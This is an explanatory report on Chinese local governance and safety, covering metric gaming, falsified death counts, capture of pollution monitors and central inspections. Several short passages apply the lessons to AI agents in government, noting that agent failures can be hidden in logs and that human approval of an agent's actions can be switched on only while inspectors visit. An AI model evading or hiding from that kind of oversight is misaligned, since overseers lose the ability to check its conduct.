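Around the end of June 2022, someone using the name ChinaDan offered nearly 24 terabytes of data from the Shanghai police for 10 bitcoin, then worth about $200,000. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shanghai data leak* reports that the seller claimed to have information on one billion people and several billion case records. The data included names, addresses, phone numbers and national identity numbers.

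The authorities neither confirmed nor denied the leak. But journalists phoned people listed in a sample of the data, and everyone who responded said their details were correct, according to Global Voices' *Possible police database breach exposes at least 1 billion citizens’ personal data* (2022). The sample was therefore probably genuine, though the figure of one billion remains the seller's claim.

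The thieves do not seem to have needed much skill. According to Dark Reading's *Big Questions Remain Around Massive Shanghai Police Data Breach*, someone had apparently left a dashboard for managing the database open to the internet, without a password, for more than a year. An appraisal at the end of 2021 could have found nothing wrong even though anyone who came across the dashboard could read the files.

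The authorities summoned Alibaba's cloud division, which hosted the data, and blamed it for running an outdated and unsecured version of the database. But MERICS's *China Data* argues that the owner of the data, in this case the police, is ultimately responsible for its security. Cities have less reason to check a supplier's work if they can blame the supplier when something goes wrong.

There is no evidence that anyone left out the password to save time or win promotion. McGregor (2022) argues that a leak was inevitable given how much information Chinese authorities collect. Competition may have made the problem worse by rewarding cities for gathering data quickly, but the police also collect data for national security and would do so even if cities did not compete.

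### DeepSeek in government offices

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that anyone could download and run on their own computers. Jiang, Li and Yuan (2025), in *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*, report that by 17 February at least eight cities had announced that they were using DeepSeek's models in government. Thome (2025), in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, reports that by early March the Chinese think tank Zhiding had counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed the models. Thome also notes that the central government had not yet announced whether it would use them.

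Most of the early systems answered questions. In Beijing, an "AI civil servant" advised companies on registration and forms at any time of day. Guiyang, in the south-west, used DeepSeek in a chatbot, its public hotline and emergency dispatch, where it could recommend first aid. A mistake there could do far more harm than a wrong answer about a form. Shenzhen told residents that it had tested its model rigorously and that human staff would still be available at all hours.

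Competition for promotion would explain such a rush, but DeepSeek was also free, famous and easy to install. Local leaders did want to be seen taking part. Zhengzhou's party secretary called on all officials to master AI models such as DeepSeek, and a development zone in Dalian held a training session for more than 1,300 people.

Within weeks of upgrading its complaints hotline, Guangzhou reported that callers waited 43% less time on average and that the system sent 97% of calls to the right place. The city was assessing its own project, and the upgrade included other new technology besides DeepSeek. Thome found no widespread reports of failures by late March 2025, when most of the systems were only a few weeks old.

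Little more is known about results in 2026. People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (August 2026) describes many uses of AI. In Suqian, AI assistants answer questions in residents' chat groups and forward complaints to local staff. In Fuyang, cameras detect street vendors who block the road, loudspeakers play a message asking them to move, and the system calls an officer if they stay. The article warns of biased algorithms, data leaks and unclear responsibility, but it gives no figures on errors, complaints or time saved. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, central guidance now tells governments to coordinate their use of large models. This could at least prevent some of the duplication that auditors found in Nanshan.

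The newspaper also describes an official in Miyun, a district of Beijing, who used AI to write a flood-control program in about a month for just over 20 yuan. The program tracks rainfall, landslide risks and the evacuation of residents, so a fault could lead to deaths. The State Council's measures would normally require it to be tested and filed, but the article does not mention either step. Any auditor would struggle to find a program this cheap, because it may lack the project approvals and acceptance records that let Nanshan's auditors trace unused modules.

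## What happens when safety is put on the scorecard?

A province that wants fewer accidents can make safety count towards its leaders' evaluations. The central government has done this with accidental deaths and pollution for more than twenty years. Local officials responded, sometimes by making factories cleaner and sometimes by making the figures look better. Du and Yi, in *Environmental Target and Government Performance in China*, note that earlier studies disagree about whether environmental targets work. They point to two obstacles: local officials have their own goals, and they know more than their superiors about local conditions.

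Researchers need a second measurement that local officials did not produce to tell real improvements from better-looking figures. The table shows the data researchers had.

| Target | Years studied | Who produced the official figures | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental deaths | 2005–2012 | Local governments | None |
| River water quality | 2000–2007 | State monitoring stations | Factories' records of output and emissions |
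| Air quality, before and after automation | 2011–2016 | City environmental bureaus, then automatic monitors | Satellites |
| Air quality, after outsourcing | 2015–2018 | Private companies hired by the environment ministry | Satellites |

### Ceilings on accidental deaths

In February 2004, after several widely reported accidents, the national work-safety agency announced "death ceilings" for the provinces, which set the maximum number of accidental deaths allowed in a year. There was a ceiling for total deaths and separate ones for coal mines, roads, fires, railways and several other categories. Exceeding a ceiling would hurt officials' chances of promotion. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the People's Daily published the counts beside the ceilings.

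Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. To test whether officials had manipulated the counts, Fisman and Wang compared each province's reported deaths with its ceiling. Accidents depend partly on luck, so a province with a ceiling of 1,000 deaths should report 1,005 about as often as 995. Instead, many provinces finished the year just below their ceilings and very few just above. The drop at the ceiling was much too sharp to be chance, and it appeared in every category.

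The break was barely visible at the end of September. It emerged in the last three months of the year, when officials could see how many more deaths they could report without exceeding the limit.

The break was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are hard to hide or to record as something else. This suggests misreporting, because a real safety drive at the end of the year, such as closing dangerous mines in December, should have reduced these accidents too. The evidence is not conclusive, since such accidents may also be harder to prevent.

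Officials could lower the death count without falsifying a document. A road death counted towards the ceiling only if the victim died within seven days of the crash. A 2007 newspaper investigation described how this gave officials a reason to keep badly injured people alive for at least a week, especially near the end of the year. Whether other deaths counted depended on definitions, and in October 2007 the safety agency had to clarify that a death at an unlicensed company was still a workplace death.

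The totals were also implausibly low from the start. According to official figures for 2005, 7.6 of every 100,000 people in China died on the roads, about half the American rate, and Chinese workplaces were almost exactly as safe as American ones.

Fisman and Wang show that officials adjusted the figures near the ceiling, but they say they cannot rule out that safety also improved. They had no independent count of deaths, so they could not determine how much of the 45% fall was genuine.

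Another weakness of the ceilings was that the agency based each year's largely on the previous year's reported deaths. A province that reported 10% fewer deaths could expect a ceiling about 5.5% lower the next year. This may be why officials who were willing to hide deaths did not hide more of them. It also meant that a province that actually made its mines much safer would face a harder target the next year.

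### "No safety, no promotion"

The national ceilings applied to provinces, but city and county officials were closer to the mines and roads. In 2005 Guangdong became the first province to give its local officials their own ceilings and deny promotion to those who exceeded them. By June 2015, 20 of the 31 provinces had adopted such "no safety, no promotion" rules.

Fisman and Wang compared provinces before and after the rules were introduced. Without the rules, a province exceeded a given ceiling 19% of the time. The rules reduced this by about 10 percentage points, or roughly half. They take this as a sign that incentives work better when officials at both levels have them.

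The evidence for this is fairly weak. The result passes only a lenient statistical test, and the rules had no clear effect when Fisman and Wang measured how far deaths were above or below the ceiling instead of whether they exceeded it. Provinces that met their ceilings had similar results with or without the rules, as we would expect if the rules mainly helped officials get the count under the ceiling. Fisman and Wang suggest that the rules may have made it easier for city and provincial officials to agree on a false figure, since both now wanted a low one.

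Provinces that met their economic growth targets were also more likely to stay under their ceilings on deaths, although the several-task model might lead us to expect a trade-off. Well-run provinces may have been good at both. But some provinces may have underreported deaths, which is much easier than preventing them and would not have required slowing mines or factories.

### Accidents that rivals can see

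Promotion contests may encourage honesty in one respect. If superiors compare two provinces, a leader who hides deaths gains at the other leader's expense, so the rival has a reason to expose the lie. But the rival has to find out about the accident first. That is probably easier with a road crash, which happens in public and may involve a truck from another province, than with a mine accident, which happens underground on company property.

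In *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, Liu (2023) tested this idea with 13,382 records of individual accidents from an online database, covering July 2000 to December 2005. Each record gave the time, place and cause of the accident, and most gave the number of deaths. More than half were coal-mine accidents and about a fifth were road accidents. Liu compared provinces affected by the new incentive with a control group, before and after the ceilings took effect in 2004.

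Reported deaths fell by 33.8% and reported accidents by 29.4%. The whole decline came from sectors where officials could not easily observe accidents in other provinces. Liu concludes that officials report more truthfully when their rivals can check.

Liu's main analysis, which compares provinces year by year, is inconclusive about roads. The estimates range from a small fall in road deaths to a large rise, and the margins of error are wide enough that road deaths could have fallen as much as deaths in other sectors. A further analysis by prefecture supports Liu's conclusion better, because reported deaths fell in other sectors with no sign of a similar fall on the roads. But when Liu analysed the data by month instead of by year, the overall decline almost disappeared, perhaps because about a fifth of the monthly figures were missing.

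Fisman and Wang also found a break at the ceiling for road deaths, so rivals evidently did not prevent all misreporting of those figures. The seven-day rule may explain part of this, because an official in another province can hear about a crash but is unlikely to know which day a victim died in hospital.

### Coal mines and their regulators

In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2017) studied reforms that moved control of China's coal industry away from the central government and later back towards it. They argue that local control makes it easier for regulators and mining companies to collude, for instance when an inspector ignores poor ventilation in return for a favour. They expected the problem to be worse where such deals were easier to arrange, perhaps because the inspector and the mine's manager were old friends.

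Jia and Nie found that death rates in coal mines were higher under decentralisation. This is a correlation, and other things may have changed along with the reforms. But the reforms both decentralised and recentralised control, so a steady trend in mine safety would not easily explain the pattern. If local control also made deaths easier to hide, the true increase was larger than the recorded one.

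Political connections seem to protect dangerous companies in a similar way. Fisman and Wang, in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, found that workers at politically connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. The pattern held for changes within the same company, so more dangerous industries cannot fully explain it. Connected companies had fewer major safety violations on record than others in years without a death but just as many in years with a fatal accident, which suggests that inspectors overlooked their violations until somebody died.

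The gap in death rates was smaller in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting safety targets. Regulators there seem to have had a reason to stand up to well-connected companies because they wanted to be promoted. But the same incentive could also have led them to help companies hide deaths, so some of the difference may come from underreporting.

Neither study suggests that competition for promotion caused the collusion. Mines bring local governments tax revenue and jobs, and their owners can do favours for inspectors. Safety targets give officials a reason to resist collusion, but the people who may be colluding still control the inspector's report.

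### Clean water upstream

Rivers provide better evidence because economists can compare water readings from monitoring stations with records from nearby factories. China built a national network of these stations in the 1990s, mainly for scientific purposes. Engineers chose the sites for their depth, current and riverbanks, often at places where the government already measured water flow. In 2003 the environment ministry set water-quality targets for the stations, and the readings began to count towards local leaders' promotion.

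A station can detect only pollution that flows past it. Suppose there are three paper mills near a station, one a kilometre upstream, one 30 kilometres upstream and one a kilometre downstream. Waste from the first mill reaches the station almost at once, waste from the second may have largely dispersed by the time it arrives, and waste from the third never reaches it. An official who cares only about the reading will therefore clean up the first mill and leave the other two alone.

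*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang) compares factories just upstream and just downstream of 161 water-quality monitoring stations from 2000 to 2007. It uses production data for 17,726 industrial firms and emissions data for 9,797 large polluters. Its main measure of water pollution is chemical oxygen demand, which reflects how much organic waste is in the water.

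Polluting factories just upstream emitted 52% to 57% less of this waste than those just downstream. They were also about 24% less productive (19% to 32%, depending on the method), meaning they got less output from the same workers, equipment and materials.

Much of the lost productivity came from equipment that cleaned the water without producing anything to sell. On average, upstream factories had about one more wastewater treatment system than downstream factories. They also used less fresh water and ran roughly 170 to 290 fewer hours a year.

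Several checks suggest that the stations caused these differences:

- The productivity gap was close to zero before 2003.
- Factories in non-polluting industries showed no gap.
- Factories upstream and downstream emitted similar amounts of air pollution, which the stations do not measure.
- The gap disappeared when He and colleagues pretended that each station was five kilometres from its true position.

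Companies reported their own emissions, and auditors checked a random selection. By law, regulators could not use these records to punish a company, so companies had little reason to falsify them. False reporting also would not easily explain the extra treatment equipment or the lost productivity.

Officials also charged upstream factories much higher waste fees than downstream factories in 2004, although the upstream factories discharged less. Nothing in national policy justified charging more per tonne of waste on one side of a station than on the other.

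This is strong evidence that a scored target can change what factories do, at least within about five kilometres of a monitoring station. Between 2002 and 2007, the average reading at the stations improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale. But officials concentrated on water that would reach a station, so people who drew water from unmonitored stretches got less protection, and the averages probably make China's rivers look cleaner than they were.

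### What cleaner production costs

In late 2005 the central government made cutting sulphur dioxide, a pollutant from burning coal, the main criterion for evaluating city mayors and party secretaries. In *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, Chen, Li and Lu (2018) examined whether this would persuade officials to carry out an environmental policy that would slow growth. They found that the new criterion caused a significant fall in emissions.

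He and colleagues estimated that a 10% cut in organic waste reduced polluting firms' productivity by 2.1% to 3.8%, and that the cuts made from 2000 to 2007 cost more than 800 billion yuan in industrial output. The total is rough because they had to apply results from factories near the stations to polluting industries across the country. It also leaves out the benefits of cleaner water, such as less digestive cancer.

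Costs on this scale help explain why officials limited the clean-up to places where it would improve the readings. These costs may also have made other kinds of safety worse. *Dying to Survive*, by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), examines a stricter environmental law passed in 2014. It raises the possibility that polluting firms, short of money after complying, spent less on preventing industrial accidents. If so, a province could meet its pollution targets partly with money that would otherwise have protected factory workers.

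### What automatic air monitors revealed

Until 2012, city environmental bureaus collected their own air-quality readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. Researchers had already found suspicious breaks in the official pollution index at 100, an important threshold for officials. But they could not tell whether officials adjusted readings only on days near the threshold or falsified the data more widely.

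Between 2012 and 2014 the government connected the monitors to a system that sent hourly readings directly to Beijing and the public. The government also increased the minimum data required for a daily average from 12 hours of readings to 20, and for an annual average from 60 days to 324. The system raised an alert if nearby monitors gave conflicting readings.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city switched over. They focused on PM10, which is dust and soot in particles no more than 10 micrometres across. The equipment for measuring PM10 had not changed, so a sudden rise in the readings would suggest that the old figures had been too low.

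Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 35% of the average level after the switch, and the higher readings lasted. Satellite measurements showed no such jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

When Greenstone and colleagues examined 74 cities one at a time, they found clear underreporting of pollution in 33. It tended to be worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. The other 41 may also have underreported, since a small amount would be hard to detect in a single city.

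Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch. The government was also publicising air pollution more at the time, so the corrected figures may not explain the whole increase. But some people had probably gone without masks in polluted air because the false readings led them to think it was clean.

Automation made recorded readings much harder to change, but officials could still interfere with the air that reached the sensor. Some sprayed water near monitors to bring down the dust. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

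Guojun He and colleagues found that automation also affected how strictly officials regulated factories. Near automatic water stations, upstream factories were about 69% less productive than downstream ones, compared with 26% near stations where technicians tested the water by hand. The estimate for automatic stations is imprecise because it rests on fewer than a thousand firms. Still, it suggests that when officials could not easily falsify a reading, they put more pressure on the factories that affected it.

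### When the city is the monitor's customer

In 2016 the environment ministry took control of air monitors from the cities and hired six private companies to run nearly 1,500 stations. It divided the cities into 12 groups and gave each company two groups, spread over several provinces to make it harder for the company to build close ties with local officials. The ministry also covered the operating costs, so no city paid the company that was checking its air.

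But the companies also sold monitoring equipment and services to local governments. Cities needed extra monitors for industrial zones and less urban areas, and were free to buy them from the company that ran their official stations. For *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), Fisman, Wang and Ye collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus signed with the six companies between 2015 and 2018.

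Before the reform, a city was no more likely to buy from the company that would later run its monitors than from the other five. Afterwards, the city's chance of signing a contract with that company in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points relative to the others. The average chance for any of the companies was 12.5% in 2015. These figures cover only pairs of cities and companies that signed at least one contract during the four years, but Fisman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they included the other pairs.

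After a city signed such a contract, its official stations reported air pollution 3% to 5% lower, while satellites detected no improvement. A city may innocently prefer to buy from technicians it already works with, but the drop in reported pollution is harder to explain that way. Readings had not drifted up or down before the contract, so it is unlikely that companies had been inflating the figures to extort contracts, or that cities were rewarding companies for earlier favours.

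No document records a deal between a city and a company, and Fisman and colleagues do not claim to have found one. Satellites also measure pollution less precisely than instruments on the ground, but that would not explain why the gap between the two sets of readings widened just after the contracts.

The contracts also seem to have changed which polluters the cities punished. Fisman and colleagues compared firms within 15 kilometres of a station with firms 30 to 45 kilometres away, whose smoke was unlikely to affect the readings. After a contract, the chance that a nearby firm would be penalised for air pollution in a given quarter fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to the distant firms, a large change given the average of about 3%. Most of the change came from more penalties for the distant firms, which tended to be smaller and less polluting. Penalties for nearby firms fell only slightly.

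Capturing the monitors lowered the readings by 3% to 5%, much less than the 35% error that automation exposed in the old reports, although the two studies cover different cities and use different methods. But even a small error may improve a city's ranking enough to relieve the pressure to clean the air. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in the more polluted cities, these contracts cancelled out 65% to 130% of the improvement that automatic monitoring would normally have brought. The range is wide because they took their estimate of the normal improvement from another study.

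### The effect of an approaching retirement

Chinese city leaders have little hope of promotion after about 57, because they normally retire at 60. Older leaders still need tax revenue and jobs for their cities, so comparing them with younger leaders helps separate those motives from the desire for promotion.

Guojun He and colleagues found that under party secretaries young enough to be promoted, upstream factories were about 43% less productive than downstream ones. Under older secretaries the gap was about 12%, which could be due to chance. Both estimates are imprecise, but the pattern also appeared when the economists followed the same secretaries as they passed the age limit. The change with age was even more abrupt in the air contracts. Fisman and colleagues found that cities whose secretaries were 57 or younger when the national legislature met in March 2018 gave more business to the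 companies that ran their monitors. There was no such increase where the secretary was 58 or older.

Older leaders may just have less energy for anything new. Still, these age differences are better evidence than anything from the solar or car industries that the hope of promotion affects safety. They do not show that good readings earned anyone a promotion.

Ambition led to real treatment equipment in the water case and to suspicious contracts in the air case. Cost may be one reason. A secretary who wanted a better water reading had to force factories to spend money, while one who wanted a better air reading could buy equipment the city might have needed anyway. Water officials may also have used cheap methods, and the larger productivity gap near automatic stations suggests that some did.

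### Which monitors made a difference

Scored targets improved conditions most clearly where an instrument measured the result and officials had direct power over the source of the problem. River pollution met both conditions, since monitoring stations measured it and a city could order a factory to install treatment equipment or shut down. Even then, the improvement was limited to the pollution that the stations could detect. With accidental deaths, local governments supplied the figures that their superiors used to judge them. The ceilings on deaths certainly changed what was reported, but their effect on safety in mines and on roads is unknown.

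Automation helped because the bureaus could no longer choose which readings to send. It did not determine who maintained the monitors or what other interests those people had. The ministry addressed part of this problem by paying the operators itself, but a company could still depend on the city it monitored for other contracts. Banning operators from selling to the cities they monitored would have removed that dependence. Fisman and colleagues suspect that the ministry avoided a ban because it might have discouraged companies from bidding.

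Satellites were useful to researchers because local officials could not influence them. But satellites cannot count dead miners, and they are too imprecise to check every monitor. For workplace deaths, the nearest equivalent might be to have someone outside the province compare the official count with records from hospitals or insurers. This would work only if local governments could not put pressure on the hospitals as well.

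Failures of AI agents, like mine accidents, are likely to be easier to hide than smog. If an agent wrongly cancels a resident's benefits, the evidence may be in a log held by the office that bought the agent or the company that supplied it, and both have reasons to keep quiet. A yearly target for "serious AI incidents" could therefore lead to very few reported incidents without making the agents any safer. Hiring a private company to test the agents would help only if that company was not also hoping to sell AI systems to the city.

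## How are central safety rules weakened or enforced on the way down?

Accurate readings protect people only if the office that receives them acts. Haining's environmental bureau knew about the solar factory's waste for five months before protesters forced the city to act. A safety rule written in Beijing usually passes through a province, a prefecture and a county before anyone applies it to a mine or a factory, and officials at each level can weaken it without openly disobeying.

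### How a rule loses force

Vague wording in central rules leaves room for delay. When no department is clearly responsible for safety in a new industry, the Work Safety Law, as amended in 2021, requires local governments to assign the job to the department that does the most similar work. Before the amendment, tourist sites had built many glass-bottomed bridges while it was still unclear who should inspect them. By 2019 Hebei had closed all 32 of its glass attractions over safety concerns. If a county puts an AI agent in its clinics, the health bureau and the data bureau could each argue that the agent is the other's responsibility.

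A province can also drop parts of a central rule when it writes its own version. National regulations ban ten activities in nature reserves, including mining, quarrying, logging and grazing. Gansu's regulations for the reserve in the Qilian Mountains banned only three of them: hunting, clearing land for crops and burning vegetation. The province amended its regulations three times without adding the other seven. In July 2017 the central authorities said in a public notice that the three banned activities were already rare, while the seven missing ones were common and did obvious damage.

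Sometimes the central government itself waives a rule for a pilot. In 2018 the State Council suspended part of its medical-device regulations in Boao Lecheng, a medical tourism zone in Hainan. The provincial government, instead of the national regulator, can now approve urgently needed foreign devices that China has not yet registered, for use in designated hospitals there. This may well benefit patients, who get treatment sooner, but the provincial government also wants the zone to succeed, which gives it a conflict of interest when it approves devices.

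The regulator may also work for an official who would lose if the rule were enforced. As party secretary of Jinxi, a county in Jiangxi, Wang Chengbing brought several heavily polluting chemical companies into the local industrial park. When they exceeded emission limits, Wang ordered the environmental authorities to fine them instead of controlling them, or to go easy on the penalties, according to an account by the party's discipline commission published on Xinhuanet. Residents complained repeatedly, but the companies went on breaking the law for a long time. The environmental bureau had the information it needed, but its boss, as Xinhua's *Sacrificing environment for economic growth, official draws scrutiny* (2026) puts it, placed economic indicators above environmental red lines.

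Penalties can be too weak even without such an order. A court convicted Tianjiayi, a chemical company in Xiangshui, Jiangsu, of pollution, fined it, and gave its chairman a suspended prison sentence. The company went on storing hazardous waste illegally, and in March 2019 the waste caught fire and exploded, killing 78 people.

### Forgiving honest mistakes

Officials who try something new can ask for leniency if it goes wrong. Shenzhen wrote this into law in 2006, allowing officials to escape blame for a failed reform if they had followed the proper procedures, gained nothing personally and not colluded with anyone against the public interest. Xi Jinping endorsed the general idea in 2016, and the party's 2019 accountability regulations extended it nationwide. The regulations allow superiors to excuse mistakes that come from inexperience in carrying out reforms, mistakes in experiments that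 no rule yet clearly restricts, and unintended errors in promoting development.

A good argument for such clauses is that an official who expects punishment for every failure will try nothing, and a city may then go without a system that would have helped its residents. The State Council gave public investment funds a similar protection in January 2025, when it told assessors not to judge a fund solely by one project or one year.

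The clause on experiments is a problem for safety because it gives officials the most protection where the rules have not caught up with the technology, which is where they know least about the risks. A mayor who deploys AI agents before anyone has written detailed rules for them can plausibly call a failure an experiment. Some local versions exclude serious safety accidents from this protection, but many smaller failures, such as wrongly refused benefits, are still covered. The lifelong accountability that the party added to its local-committee regulations in 2026 reduces officials' protection, and a mayor cannot know in advance whether superiors will apply that rule or the clause on experiments.

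### The central government's tools

The central government's best-known answer to local leniency is the environmental inspection. Between December 2015 and late 2017, inspection teams covered all 31 provinces in five rounds. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) describes how the inspections worked. A team made up mostly of central and provincial officials spent four or five weeks in a province, examining how local officials enforced the rules as well as what companies were doing. It visited companies unannounced and opened hotlines and mailboxes for complaints. The local environmental bureau had to investigate and answer every complaint. The inspectors could examine city officials' work directly, whereas each level of government normally supervises only the level below it.

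The teams investigated more than 135,000 complaints and punished over 29,000 companies. The authorities detained 1,527 people and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. Fines totaled 1.4 billion yuan, or about 48,000 yuan per punished company, which is a small amount for a power station. The threat to officials' careers probably created more pressure than the fines.

Another tool is to move regulators out of local control. Jia and Nie found that coal-mine death rates were higher when local governments controlled the industry, which is one reason to try this. In 2016 the central government began turning county environmental bureaus into branches of the city bureaus, and gave provincial bureaus the main say over who led the city ones. A county party secretary then has less power to do what Wang did in Jinxi. But the bureaus now answer to a city whose leaders have their own growth targets,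 and the change did not cover every kind of regulator.

Personal liability puts pressure on local leaders rather than regulators. Rules issued in 2018 make a locality's party secretary and head of government jointly responsible for work safety, so neither can leave it entirely to the other. The penalties over the Qilian reserve reached officials as senior as a vice-governor. But heavier penalties also give officials more reason to hide accidents, unless detection improves too.

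Publicly naming violators takes the central government very little effort. In February 2023, after the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, made a surprise two-day visit to Henan, his ministry named several state-owned energy and steel companies that had broken pollution rules (South China Morning Post, *China’s environment chief names and shames state-owned pollution cheats in snap inspection*, 2023). In June 2025, inspectors also named three cities in Inner Mongolia and Shandong, criticising them for bringing in heavily polluting industries without limiting their capacity and for letting companies miss deadlines to cut emissions (Hou and Yuan, *Inspectors rip cities over air pollution management*, 2025). The effect of naming alone is hard to judge because inspections and penalties usually accompany it.

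### What remains after the inspectors leave

Karplus and Wu tested whether the first round of inspections had a lasting effect on coal power plants. The teams reached different provinces at different times, so Karplus and Wu could use frequent sulphur dioxide readings from individual plants to compare those under inspection with similar plants elsewhere. Sulphur dioxide fell by 25% to 27% during an inspection and returned to its old level about two months after the team left.

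The relapse suggests that the plants had been polluting because managers had too little reason to reduce pollution, even though they knew how. If they had not known how, the inspection would have taught them, and the readings would have stayed low. Some of the temporary fall came from generating less electricity, and the plants generated more than before once the inspectors left. Automatic monitoring was already in place, so the central government could presumably see the relapse, but it did not stop it.

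Plants that answered to the central government relapsed fastest, while those that answered to local government stayed cleaner for longer, so local leaders were not always to blame for weak enforcement. City bureaus have little power over companies that report to Beijing, and these companies faced little pressure once the inspectors left. Plants that drew public complaints cleaned up more during the inspection but relapsed sooner, and residents were no more likely to complain about the dirtier plants.

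Other researchers found longer-lasting effects. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China*, studied air quality in whole cities and concluded that the improvement outlasted the first round of inspections, mainly for sulphur dioxide and PM10. *Has central environmental protection inspection improved air quality* also reports lasting gains, and argues from interviews that the inspections strengthened the bureaus' everyday work. Huo (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Sinking Regulation*, studied listed companies from 2012 to 2020 and found that after inspectors arrived in a province, heavy polluters permanently cut their investment in subsidiaries there by about 8%.

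These results may all be right. A power plant can turn its cleaning equipment down again in a day, but a company that has cancelled a factory will not revive it just because the inspectors have left. If the company builds in another province instead, the pollution has only moved. In the studies of city air, it is also harder to separate the effect of the inspections from other changes in those years, including a national air-pollution plan with a deadline at the end of 2017. Karplus and Wu's evidence is the most direct on whether a temporary visit changes daily behaviour, and it suggests that behaviour changes mostly during the visit.

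The central government seems to have recognised this. In 2018 it sent teams back to check on earlier violations, and it then made the inspections regular. Companies have more reason to install permanent equipment if they expect inspectors to return.

The power plants are probably the closer comparison for AI agents, because an office can turn on human approval for an agent's actions when inspectors arrive and turn it off when they leave. Doing so requires no construction and leaves little trace unless someone keeps the logs.

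### Coal stoves in 2017 and power cuts in 2021

When one target takes priority over everything else, officials may enforce it so hard that they cause a different kind of harm. The national air plan gave Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei until the end of 2017 to cut fine-particle pollution by about a quarter. In April 2017 the environment ministry sent 5,600 inspectors on a year-long operation in Beijing, Tianjin and 26 nearby cities. Replacing household coal stoves with gas or electric heating was one of the quickest ways to clean the winter air. Hebei planned to convert about 1.8 million rural households that year and reported converting about 2.5 million.

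Some places removed the stoves before the gas had arrived, and demand for gas then exceeded supply. Hebei declared a gas-shortage alert in late November. Several primary schools in Hebei's Quyang County held lessons outdoors because it was warmer in the sun than in the unheated classrooms. On 4 December the ministry told all 28 cities to let people burn coal wherever the new heating was not ready.

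Average fine-particle pollution in the 28 cities was 25% lower that winter than the winter before, though favourable weather helped. But officials had a target and a deadline for cutting pollution, and no comparable target for keeping people warm.

Energy targets had a similar effect in 2021. The central government required provinces to reduce their energy use per yuan of output, and many also faced limits on total energy use. In August the planning commission gave nine provinces, including Guangdong and Jiangsu, its most serious warning because their energy use per yuan had risen in the first half of the year. They had about four months to make up the difference. Yunnan ordered cement makers to cut September's output by at least 80% from August's level, and producers of industrial silicon and yellow phosphorus to cut theirs by 90% until the end of the year.

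Some power cuts that autumn had causes other than these targets. In the north-east, coal was scarce and expensive, and generators lost money on electricity sold at regulated prices. Cuts there reached homes and traffic lights. At a foundry in Liaoyang, the ventilation lost power and 23 workers went to hospital with gas poisoning. That accident is better evidence of the danger of sudden power cuts than of the effects of energy targets.

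The Politburo had warned against "campaign-style" carbon reduction in July, two months before the worst cuts, but the warning had little effect on provinces that still had to meet the target by December. In October, the State Council told local governments to stop blanket shutdowns. In December, the central authorities stopped counting new renewable energy against a province's allowance, which, unlike the warning, gave officials a reason to behave differently.

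Carbon targets still compete with growth. In interviews between 2022 and 2025, officials in 18 provinces told Zhou and Richardson-Barlow that they were under pressure to deliver both. In the researchers' model, local governments put more effort into cutting carbon emissions when the economy is growing faster and promotion prospects are better. If the same is true of safety rules, enforcement will be weakest where money is short and the local leader has little hope of promotion.

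Something like the gas shortage could happen with AI. If a scandal led Beijing to make AI accidents a veto target, a cautious mayor might switch off every AI agent in the city, including one that dispatches ambulances, before staff were ready to take over.

### The campaign against false achievements

The governance-performance campaign of 2026 used campaign-style enforcement to change how local leaders seek credit. It began in late February, ahead of a round of leadership changes from provinces down to townships. The party wanted officials to pursue lasting improvements in people's lives, even if the results weren't immediately visible, and to stop building vanity projects that left behind debts and hidden dangers.

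The central authorities sent 12 guidance teams to 30 places and organisations, and lower levels sent another 2,084 teams, according to 新华网. Officials studied Xi's speeches, listed their own failings and had to correct them. They also studied cautionary cases, 37 compiled by the centre and 1,981 by the provinces. At a Politburo study session, Xi called for correcting the tendency to value development over safety and disaster relief over prevention, 新华网 reports.

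By late August the authorities had publicly named 12 cases, seven about places or organisations and five about individual officials. Xinhua's *中央层面树立和践行正确政绩观学习教育工作专班、中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起政绩观偏差问题* (2026) describes the largest fraud, in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi. Nanning had given 15 plots of land to three city-owned companies for free, and the companies had already built public projects on them. In 2024 the city altered the original documents to show prices between 840,000 and 500 million yuan. The companies paid these prices from their own funds, and the city recorded the money as revenue, then returned it as land compensation. One plot went through this cycle 18 times. The scheme inflated the city's reported revenue by 2.83 billion yuan.

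The case in Jiuquan, a city in Gansu, is closer to a safety failure. A committee developing the city's new district wanted to landscape a sports park with water features. It obtained 55.95 million yuan from special treasury bonds meant for underground pipe networks by describing the project as a flood channel and pollution treatment, partly by calling a footpath a maintenance road. It spent 38.16 million yuan on planted islands, viewing platforms and other scenery, which seriously obstructed the flow of floodwater.

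In the third case Xinhua describes, Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, falsely told its superiors that two financing companies had cleared their hidden government debts.

新华网 reports the five individual cases, which include Wang Chengbing's. In another, Long Yong, who ran a district of Panzhihua, in Sichuan, held dozens of investment events and signed agreements worth billions of yuan, of which less than 7% turned into actual investment. Ren Huashan, party secretary of Wen'an county in Hebei, started several demolition projects at once without enough money to finish them. Some villagers could not move into their new homes on time, and workers went unpaid.

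Wang, Long and Ren had all moved to more senior posts by the time they came under investigation. Nobody has shown that they were promoted because of the projects, but the projects evidently did not prevent their promotion. All five officials had also committed other serious violations, and investigators referred the suspected crimes in every case to prosecutors. The cases are therefore little evidence of what happens to an otherwise honest official who builds something useless or unsafe.

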